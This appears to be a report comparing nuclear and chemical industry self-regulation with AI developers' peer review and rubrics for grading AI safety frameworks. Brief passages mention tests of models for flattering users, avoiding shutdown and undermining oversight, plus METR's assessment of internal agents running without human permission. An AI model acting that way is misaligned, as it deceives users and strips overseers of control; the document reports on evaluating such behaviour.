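The main difference between WANO and INPO is that no single regulator can step in when an operator ignores WANO's advice, because WANO's members answer to many governments. INPO also monitors American plants more closely than the foreign plants in its region, sending American plants a summary of their performance twice a quarter and foreign plants one summary a quarter. INPO now shares less with WANO because American export controls have become more complex in recent years.

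### Whether nuclear peer review works

American plants perform well by INPO's figures. At the end of 2024 the median plant was able to supply more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near their lowest levels ever. But scrams, or rapid emergency reactor shutdowns, became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The industry also wants to halve the number of serious events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from its 2021 level, which INPO says is proving difficult.

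It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American operator is a member, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with. Comparing the years before and after 1979 does not help much either, because the accident also changed regulation, training and the attitudes of plant owners. Serious accidents are so rare that even several decades without one are little evidence of how far the risk has fallen. Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

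The main study of INPO is a 1994 book by Joseph Rees. According to King and Lenox, Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also noted that INPO had favourable circumstances, since the industry had few companies and government regulation limited the economic competition between them. He called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because it could punish companies that ignored INPO and check on the programme from outside. King and Lenox suspect that INPO succeeded because of these enforceable sanctions.

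American officials reached a similar view when they considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, told reporters that any new industry body would come in addition to strong federal regulation. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, which summarizes the commission's report for the British rail industry, says the key idea is that such a body would be a "supplement" to regulation. According to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*, the commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable standards while acting as the industry's main lobbyist. INPO avoids that conflict by staying out of public campaigns and legislation to promote nuclear power.

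### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

The chemical industry had a comparable crisis in 1984, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

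Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programme to run but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none at the time of King and Lenox's study.

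Economists would expect such a programme to suffer from adverse selection, where poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, where members may do less than they promised because nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, where a company enjoys the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it. Other scholars argued that embarrassment, new values and shared knowledge could keep members honest without formal penalties.

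King and Lenox could test these views because many chemical companies had not joined and American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first had to make emissions comparable, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency action after a spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so their weights were 1 and 1/5,000.

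Large plants also tend to emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, which they derived from its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers they estimated from the data. A plant's score is its actual emissions minus E*, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant pollutes more than others of its size and type. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the average improved each year.

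Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. They may have joined for cover, but they also had the most to learn. They did not catch up after joining. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year (standard error 0.014) than those of otherwise similar non-members. The gap is statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

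King and Lenox then compared each company only with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

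The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half in these years. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that non-members' annual rate of improvement had risen by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. A trade association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall in emissions as the programme's success.

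King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in the study. Their main model explains less than 7% of the variation in companies' improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes also cover more than toxic emissions.

The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one American chemical company harmed other companies. They found that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the companies set up their self-regulatory institution. Together with King and Lenox's results, this suggests that a programme can reassure outsiders before it changes how members behave. King and Lenox recognised this danger, noting that an industry can protect its reputation by influencing public opinion, whereas a fishing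 community has to protect the fish to save its fishery.

### Accidents, and the effect of adding certification

Later studies of the programme's early years reached different results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme.

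The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins, the researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join and which they assumed did not directly affect accidents. That assumption may not hold, because a company under pressure over pollution might also run its plants more carefully. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

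This may be because accidents hurt the company itself, by destroying its equipment and injuring its workers, while most of the damage from emissions falls on other people. King and Lenox note that members can benefit from sharing good practices when these are also profitable for the company that adopts them. If this explanation is right, exchanges among competitors help most with problems that each company already wants to solve. An AI developer wants to prevent theft of its models whatever its rivals do, but it has much less reason to delay a profitable release.

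From 2005 the chemical association required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, it found no statistically discernible effect, although certification should have helped if the programme had failed only because nobody checked. An earlier draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had reported a preliminary finding that certification reduced emissions.

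*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no statistically significant effect. Both studies make it hard to argue that adding an outside certifier turned a weak programme into a strong one, though a small improvement could have gone undetected.

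Part of the trouble may be what the original codes required. A certifier can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction programme without finding out whether its waste is falling fast enough. Similarly, a compliance review can confirm that an AI developer follows its safety framework even if the framework commits it to little.

The programme continues, and nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, according to *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) from the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called. The council also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, readers cannot tell whether Responsible Care contributed to the reduction.

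### What AI developers do with one another

AI developers have tested each other's models and shared information about threats, and several have taken part in a joint assessment by an outside body. None of these exercises involved one developer reviewing another's safety framework.

In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August both published their findings. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, as Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports. Anthropic looked for tendencies such as flattering users, trying to avoid being shut down and helping people misuse the model, and tested whether the models could undermine safety evaluations and human oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings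 from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). These tests ran with some of the models' usual external safeguards switched off.

The exercise made good use of what competitors know. Each company could run tests it had developed on its own models against the other's, and see whether they found problems the other had missed. OpenAI (2025) said that this helps ensure that developers keep testing models against new and challenging scenarios. But the exercise tested only models, so it could not show whether OpenAI had set the thresholds in its framework at the right level, or whether Anthropic was following its own policy. The results were also soon out of date, since OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published its findings.

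Unlike INPO's reports, both sets of findings were public from the start. Customers and other researchers could read them, but neither company could promise the other's staff the confidentiality that INPO relies on to get frank answers. This mattered little for tests of public models, which require staff to share little in confidence, but it would matter far more if a reviewer had to ask employees whether managers had skipped a required evaluation.

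The Frontier Model Forum provides a more private channel. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that it spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover.

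Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can share information about vulnerabilities in models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules). They can also share information about people who may be trying to attack or manipulate their models, and about dangerous model abilities they discover, such as helping to make biological weapons. Members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

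This exchange is closer to INPO's reports on equipment failures than to its plant reviews. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can test its own models for the weakness, but nobody visits to check whether it did. The evidence from the chemical industry would also support this kind of exchange, since every member wants to prevent attacks on its models. Outsiders can check little of it. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so readers cannot see how anyone would enforce it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote in May that companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they can share information responsibly.

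METR came closer to INPO's procedure in a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside a developer start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

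METR then wrote a private report for each developer. The developers decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report.

Until it approved the use of its non-public information, each developer could withdraw without public notice. It could also have this information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned such redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have made it easier to recruit four rivals, but it also removed the pressure that a rating puts on the weakest of them.

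Because METR does not compete with the developers, the pilot avoided some of the problems of review by rivals, but it also gave up part of the benefit. An engineer on an INPO team takes ideas from the plant she visits back to her own, while METR's staff must keep most of what they learn about one developer within METR unless that developer agrees to share it.

### Which nuclear conditions AI developers have

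Like the nuclear operators of 1979, frontier AI developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. They also share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them. They have a channel for exchanging warnings, and four of them have accepted private reports from the same reviewer. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, so the arrangement may become regular.

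Membership is much less complete in AI than in nuclear power. INPO includes every American nuclear operator, but the Frontier Model Forum does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. A developer with weak safeguards can decline to join, and a member can leave if a review becomes uncomfortable. A nuclear operator that did the same would have to answer to its regulator and insurer.

Competition is also more direct among AI developers. Rees thought INPO benefited from regulation that limited competition between utilities. Some utilities now compete and still share what they learn, so rivalry does not rule out peer review. But advice on testing a model may improve a rival's product, whereas advice on maintaining a pump is unlikely to win customers away from the plant that gave it. Anthropic's commitment to delay includes a condition about competitors, which shows how much a developer fears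 falling behind. If several developers agreed to delay their models, they might have to show that they were not simply restricting competition.

Developers could themselves supply some of what is missing. For example, they could lend staff to a common reviewer for a year or two, have it report to their chief executives in person, and agree to a confidential rating. An insurer that covers several developers could ask to see the reviews before setting premiums, as the nuclear insurer does. Proposals for an industry body like this already exist.

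AI developers cannot create a regulator themselves, and no American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Andrew King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need clear and impartial evaluation and discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation. Campaigners can put some pressure on AI developers by publishing grades, but they can't inspect a company's records or order it to stop.

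Developers also lack a common standard. INPO's teams can judge every plant against the same objectives in the same 15 areas, but each AI developer has written its own framework with its own thresholds. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic would have to choose between Anthropic's rules, OpenAI's rules and her own opinion of what is safe.

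## Criteria that others can check

If peer reviewers work from written criteria, they have to look for the same things, and outsiders can see where they disagree. Without such criteria, an OpenAI engineer might judge Anthropic's framework by her own opinion of what is safe. She might be right, but Anthropic could not prepare for her review and nobody else could check it. A colleague might read the same framework, focus on different passages and reach the opposite conclusion.

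A reviewer who wants to judge whether a developer tests its models often enough should publish her criterion before she reads any framework, so that she can't shape it to favour a company she already admires. She should name the evidence that counts, such as a stated interval between tests, and describe what a framework must contain to earn each score. A second rater should score the same text without seeing her scores, and the developer needs a way to correct factual mistakes. She should also attach the result to a dated version of the framework. Anthropic first promised to test every three months and later every six, so an undated score could refer to either promise.

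These precautions let other people check a judgement, but two raters can give identical scores on a criterion that has little to do with safety. A review's usefulness depends largely on which criteria the reviewer picks and how narrowly she words them. Researchers have published both a short rubric that relies on expert graders and a long list of narrower criteria.

### Seven criteria and six grades

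*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and divides them into 21 indicators, which are more specific questions for the grader to consider.

| Criterion | What the grader considers |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether logic, evidence and expert opinion support the claim that the framework would keep risk acceptable |
| Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision |
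| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet, and whether the company has the skills and resources |
| Compliance | Clear responsibilities, incentives, monitoring and oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff who carry out the framework have enough resources and autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear and complete, and come with reasons |
| External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework and audits of how the company applies it |

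Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework is adequate. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. The remaining two criteria concern what outsiders can find out.

Graders give each criterion a letter from A, the "gold standard", to F. The grade depends on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework gets a C if it meets the core of the criterion with effort just short of what the stakes warrant, and a D if it meets the criterion only partially with effort clearly short of that level. The same descriptions apply to all seven criteria, so each grader must decide what separates a C from a D on robustness, for example. Alaga and colleagues concede that the middle grades may be hard to tell apart and that different graders may reach inconsistent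 results.

They suggest three ways of applying the rubric. In a survey, independent experts grade each framework, and the organisers report the average and spread of the grades. In a Delphi study, participants complete the same survey, read one another's anonymous reasons, meet for a workshop and can then change their grades. The discussion may expose mistakes, but participants may also defer to the best-known expert. In an audit, the graders sign confidentiality agreements, read internal documents and interview staff.

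The choice of method matters because outsiders cannot see much of what the rubric covers. One indicator is whether the people who implement the framework are free from interference by groups such as the product team. An auditor could ask them, but a survey participant who has read only the published framework would mostly be guessing, and the average of 20 guesses may look more precise than it is.

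Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. If an A is worth five points and an F nothing, a framework with As on five criteria and Fs on credibility and robustness would average 3.6, between a B and a C, even though it would not keep anyone safe. Anyone who needs one number could instead multiply the scores for the rubric's three categories, effectiveness, adherence and assurance. This framework would then score zero, because credibility and robustness are the effectiveness criteria. The formula Alaga and colleagues sketch also gives each category a weight, but the weights would not change any ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a power.

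The rubric remains a proposal in their paper, which illustrates it with five invented frameworks.

### Sixty-five narrower criteria

Stelling and colleagues leave less to the grader's judgment by giving each of their 65 criteria a checklist of what the text should contain. One criterion requires the framework to state the greatest risk the company will accept in each field, though describing a scenario is enough. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

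The scale has seven possible scores:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the subject.
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject.
- 25%: it gives limited information.
- 50%: it gives a reasonable amount of information but leaves important gaps.
- 75%: it gives substantial detail with minor gaps.
- 90%: it gives comprehensive detail.
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard.

The scoring scale has smaller steps at its ends because the researchers think it takes more precision to tell no mention from a bare mention than to tell one middling answer from another. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company may do.

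One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, which were identifying, analysing and treating risks, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, including the passages each score was based on, so a company that disagrees can point to the sentence it thinks the raters misread.

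Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and no company exceeded 50% in any dimension. Some of the most consistent gaps concern unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for them, and the other three scored at most 10%.

The raters checked only whether a commitment was there, so a company could earn credit for hiring outside auditors who lacked the skill or independence to find problems. The scale's wording makes this limit easy to miss, because its full definitions say that implementation "appears thorough" at 75% and "is exemplary" at 100%, although the raters saw no implementation. When SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. A reader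 could easily conclude that someone had inspected the safeguards. Definitions such as "the framework names the measure, the person responsible and the deadline" would have been less likely to mislead.

### Whether two raters would agree

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score the same passage differently, and they revised their scores until few disagreements remained. They do not report how often two raters agreed before any discussion. The reviewers also started from a colleague's scores, which may have kept their own scores closer to the colleague's than if they had scored independently.

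Even a high rate of agreement can mislead when most scores are low. Suppose two raters each read 100 passages and decide whether a firm commitment is present. Each answers "absent" 80 times and "present" 20 times, and they agree on 74 passages. That sounds respectable, but raters who handed out the same answers at random would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

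κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. In this example κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance. The correction would matter for safety frameworks because nearly every company scores 0% or 10% on many of the 65 criteria.

METR's unscored comparison of the frameworks allows a rough check of one criterion, how well the frameworks describe their thresholds in words. METR lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues scored all nine at 25% or 50% on this criterion. They gave 10% to Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, the three companies that METR leaves out. So two organisations with different methods separated the same nine companies from the same three. But they agreed on a fairly easy question,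 and METR's list cannot confirm that Anthropic deserves 50% and Magic 25%.

A Delphi study would produce better evidence if its organisers published the grades from before the workshop as well as the final ones. The first set would show how much experts agree when they grade alone. A wide spread in those grades would suggest that the criterion is too vague. Discussion can hide this problem, because it can lead graders to agree without making the wording clearer.

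### How weights change a ranking

Raters who agree on every score can still disagree about which developer ranks first, because they may weight the criteria differently. The following example has two developers and three criteria.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with criterion 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 75 | 10 | 25 | 36.7 | 30 |
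| Developer B | 10 | 50 | 25 | 28.3 | 33.75 |
| Best score on each | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

With equal weights, A leads comfortably. If the reviewer doubles the weight of the second criterion, A's average becomes (75 + 2 × 10 + 25) / 4 = 30 and B's becomes (10 + 2 × 50 + 25) / 4 = 33.75, so B leads even though neither company has changed its framework. B overtakes A once the second criterion has more than 1.625 times the weight of the first, because A is 65 points ahead on the first and B is 40 points ahead on the second. The third criterion's weight cannot affect the order because both developers have the same score on it.

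The bottom row gives what Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies the best text on every criterion. For the twelve real frameworks it is 54%, three times the median. This is useful for answering a developer who says that nobody could promise more, because other companies already do. The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75% against a median of 20%. The researchers think companies may be able to borrow board committees and internal audits from banking or aviation. For analysing risk the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods to copy.

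The ceiling depends on promises that companies may not keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capability. These companies may have found better practices, or they may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling also changes between editions, so anyone comparing scores over time has to check which edition they come from. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an earlier ceiling of 53%, with Anthropic at 35%.

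### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Meta well behind, at 5%. Differences in how they weighted their criteria help explain only part of this disagreement.

SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind are too close to rank one company above the other. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. Meta scored 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance, an average of 21.25%. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%, an average of 20.5%. If the treatment of risks counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. On these rounded figures, it would also lead if it had scored one level higher for using and publishing risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could contribute to harm. Google DeepMind received 25% on this criterion and Meta received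 50%. The criterion makes up 4% of the total, so one level higher would have added a percentage point to Google DeepMind's score.

However, Meta's lowest score on the four dimensions is 15%, so no weighted average of them could be as low as 5%. The gap must come from AI Lab Watch's decision to consider conduct as well as the text. In the text, Meta had given detailed threat scenarios and said how it would watch for new risks after release.

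SaferAI used a wider range of documents in 2024, including system cards and research papers. It stopped partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and partly because a paper may describe a practice that the company has since dropped. Anthropic, for instance, described an open-ended search for harmful behaviour in 2022, but its framework did not commit it to continuing. The narrower scope makes the scores easier to check, but good work that a company never promised to do no longer counts.

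### Commitments that weakened

Stelling and colleagues kept their method fixed, so they could compare versions when two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give such experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. The final version left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

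Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold covered models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. Google DeepMind had also promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, through adversarial testing and revised threat models. It now says it may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary. Both companies lost marks on the relevant criteria.

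The study found no clear justification for these changes, but the changes do not prove that either company became less careful. A company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or drop a rule that turned out to be mistaken. Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not, so readers could at least dispute its reasons. Under fixed criteria, a company loses marks for loosening any rule, so the reviewer still has to read the company's explanation, if it gives one.

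It can also be unclear which document to score. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. They stated the version and their reason, so readers can tell that the 34% score does not apply to version 3.

### Making a vague promise checkable

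Anthropic's 2025 policy included a clause that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether it consulted ten experts or none, so a reviewer who grades the clause as written has nothing to check.

Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such options with conditions that trigger consultation. They also describe how to translate a framework into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, first states the outcome it wants and then lists what has to be in place to achieve it. For the clause about experts, the outcome might be that qualified outsiders challenge the company's assessment while it can still change its decision. Possible controls are:

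- The company keeps an up-to-date list of outside experts for each type of risk.
- It consults at least two of them whenever a test result comes within ten percentage points of a threshold.
- The experts receive the results ten working days before the decision.
- The person who makes the decision answers the experts' advice in writing.

When others can check the criteria, a reviewer can take a random sample of past decisions and mark each control as present or absent. If an expert received the results only the day before a launch, the reviewer can report that specific lapse, and the company knows what to fix.

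Yes-or-no answers miss differences in quality, though. A company could consult two friendly experts who always approve, answer them politely and pass every control. Homewood and colleagues offer a second approach, which grades how well established a process is on a scale of five levels from the Institute of Internal Auditors. They illustrate it with a promise to forecast when models will reach a threshold. Applied to expert advice, it might look like this:

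| Level | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Staff consult outsiders when somebody thinks of it |
| 2. Repeatable | The company has a written procedure and usually follows it |
| 3. Defined and managed | The company consults experts in every case that meets the trigger and uses their advice in its decisions |
| 4. Sustained | The company tracks whether the advice proved right and improves its choice of experts and questions |
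| 5. Optimized | Independent reviewers confirm that the process is among the best anywhere, and the company keeps testing new methods |

The company sets a target in advance, often level 3, since not every process has to be excellent. A reviewer who finds a process at level 2 can explain what is missing.

Controls are common in finance and technology, so reviewers know how to test them, but they can be too rigid when risks change quickly. Few reviewers use maturity levels to check compliance, and the levels take a lot of work to write. They also favour lasting processes over single repairs, and a company with a serious security hole needs the repair first. With either method, the company may write its own criteria. It could turn a vague promise into five precise but trivial controls, so the reviewer must also judge whether meeting them would achieve the intended outcome.

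### What international standards add

If every developer writes its own controls, a reviewer still cannot compare developers. International standards could supply a common starting point. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards, including ISO 31000 for risk in general and ISO/IEC 23894 for AI.

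The comparison found that the frameworks often leave basic steps unstated. A developer may set a capability threshold without explaining why it chose that level, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to require both explanations. Reviewers could use them to examine whether two developers' "high" levels represent similar amounts of risk, which the labels alone don't show.

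The standards also distinguish communication, which means giving people information, from consultation, which means asking for feedback that the organisation expects to influence its decisions. This distinction helps with the friendly experts, because a company that sends its results to outsiders after making its decision has only communicated with them. A reviewer can show this from the dates and decision records.

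But the standards rarely mention having outsiders stress-test a system, and the general ones do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, while some developers' frameworks cover both. The standards are also abstract and were written without frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while xAI revised its framework after about six months. A standard may suit lasting requirements, such as giving reasons for a threshold, but not the threshold itself.

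### Whether detailed criteria reward paperwork

A developer can raise its score in a text-based review by writing more. Amazon has the highest score for protecting its models from theft, 74%, partly because it spends nearly three pages on its security and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored 0% because it wrote only that it had appropriate standards. xAI's security may be worse than Amazon's, but readers cannot tell that from the scores. Cohere, which came last overall, has the top score for explaining how it decides which risks matter most.

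Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company may score below a careless one that has a more detailed document, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to describe in public. This reply has some merit, because a company can drop an undocumented practice without outsiders noticing, whereas Amazon's customers can ask whether it still uses the encryption it named. The researchers also credit some third-party checks even when the company makes few firm promises, since an auditor can see what the company does.

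A reviewer can guard against paperwork replacing safety work by asking for evidence that a company would find hard to produce without doing the work. For example, a record of a release that the company delayed, with the test result that caused the delay, is much better evidence than a written procedure for delaying releases, which is easy to draft. However, a company whose models never came near a threshold would have no such record. The reviewer would also have to see internal documents, so detailed public criteria are not enough on their own.

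Writing more also carries a legal risk that may deter developers. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A precise promise earns a higher rating, but breaking it can lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to accept the lower score.

### Criteria for advice and for a certificate

Reviewers who aim to help a developer improve can use criteria that no developer meets. All twelve companies scored 0% for stating in numbers both the harm they would tolerate and its probability, such as less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. This criterion cannot distinguish good frameworks from bad ones, but it shows all twelve companies what to work on. None of them would qualify for a certificate that required it. That might be the right outcome if safety depends on the requirement, but the certifier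 would have to justify the requirement before refusing every company.

Advice also needs to include a next step. Alaga and colleagues admit that their rubric gives companies a sense of what to improve but not how, so a safety team that received an E for robustness would learn little about what to do next. The written suggestions from Stelling and colleagues are more useful to that team than the percentages beside them. A formative reviewer can also add a criterion during the review if she discovers a new problem, because the developer loses nothing by hearing about it.

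To be fair to applicants, a certifier has to fix the criteria and the pass mark beforehand. She also has to show that different raters reach the same result, and test what the company does as well as what it has written. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to a company's own experiments with managing risk than to holding it to account from outside, because so many commitments are optional or postponed. The frameworks they reviewed would therefore be a poor basis for certification.

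A certifier should also not let strength in one area make up for a serious weakness in another. If a certificate required at least 25 on every criterion, developers A and B in the earlier example would both fail, A on the second criterion and B on the first, however the criteria were weighted. An average works better for advice, since it shows a company's general progress even if one part lags.

Finally, a certificate needs an expiry date, but a fixed period may be too long. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025 and version 3 the following February. A one-year certificate issued when version 2.2 was published would have stayed valid for about three months after version 3 replaced it.

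## When feedback turns into a verdict

A developer that asks for comments on a draft has good reason to show the reviewer its weak points. If it has applied for a certificate, it may be refused the certificate for showing them. The reviewer may ask the same questions and find the same faults in both cases, but other people will use the findings differently.

A reviewer can turn her findings into a judgement by giving a grade or ranking, which lets people compare developers without reading the findings. She can also name the developer when she publishes the findings, or set a pass mark. Somebody else can then attach a consequence, such as a fine, a blocked release, higher insurance premiums or a lost contract. The consequence matters most, because developers can ignore a grade that nobody acts on, and a regulator can block a release without a grade.

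A review is formative if the developer's own staff will use a bad result to fix the fault. It is summative if someone else will use the result to decide whether the developer gets something it wants, such as permission, money, customers or a good reputation. Many reviews are both. In reviews of American nuclear plants, for example, the staff get advice and the insurer gets a rating.

Two proposals from June 2026 show why the reader has to ask about the consequences of an evaluation. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, should evaluate every frontier model before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release.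 CAISI's testers might do the same work under either plan, but only Anthropic's would let the government stop a model because of what they found.

### How a developer adapts to higher stakes

The developer's staff are likely to become less candid once a fine or a launch depends on their answers, because the company's lawyers will want to read those answers before the reviewer does. Without lying, the lawyers can limit each answer to the exact question asked or advise staff not to put doubts in writing. The reviewer then doesn't hear the tentative concerns that often lead to the most useful findings.

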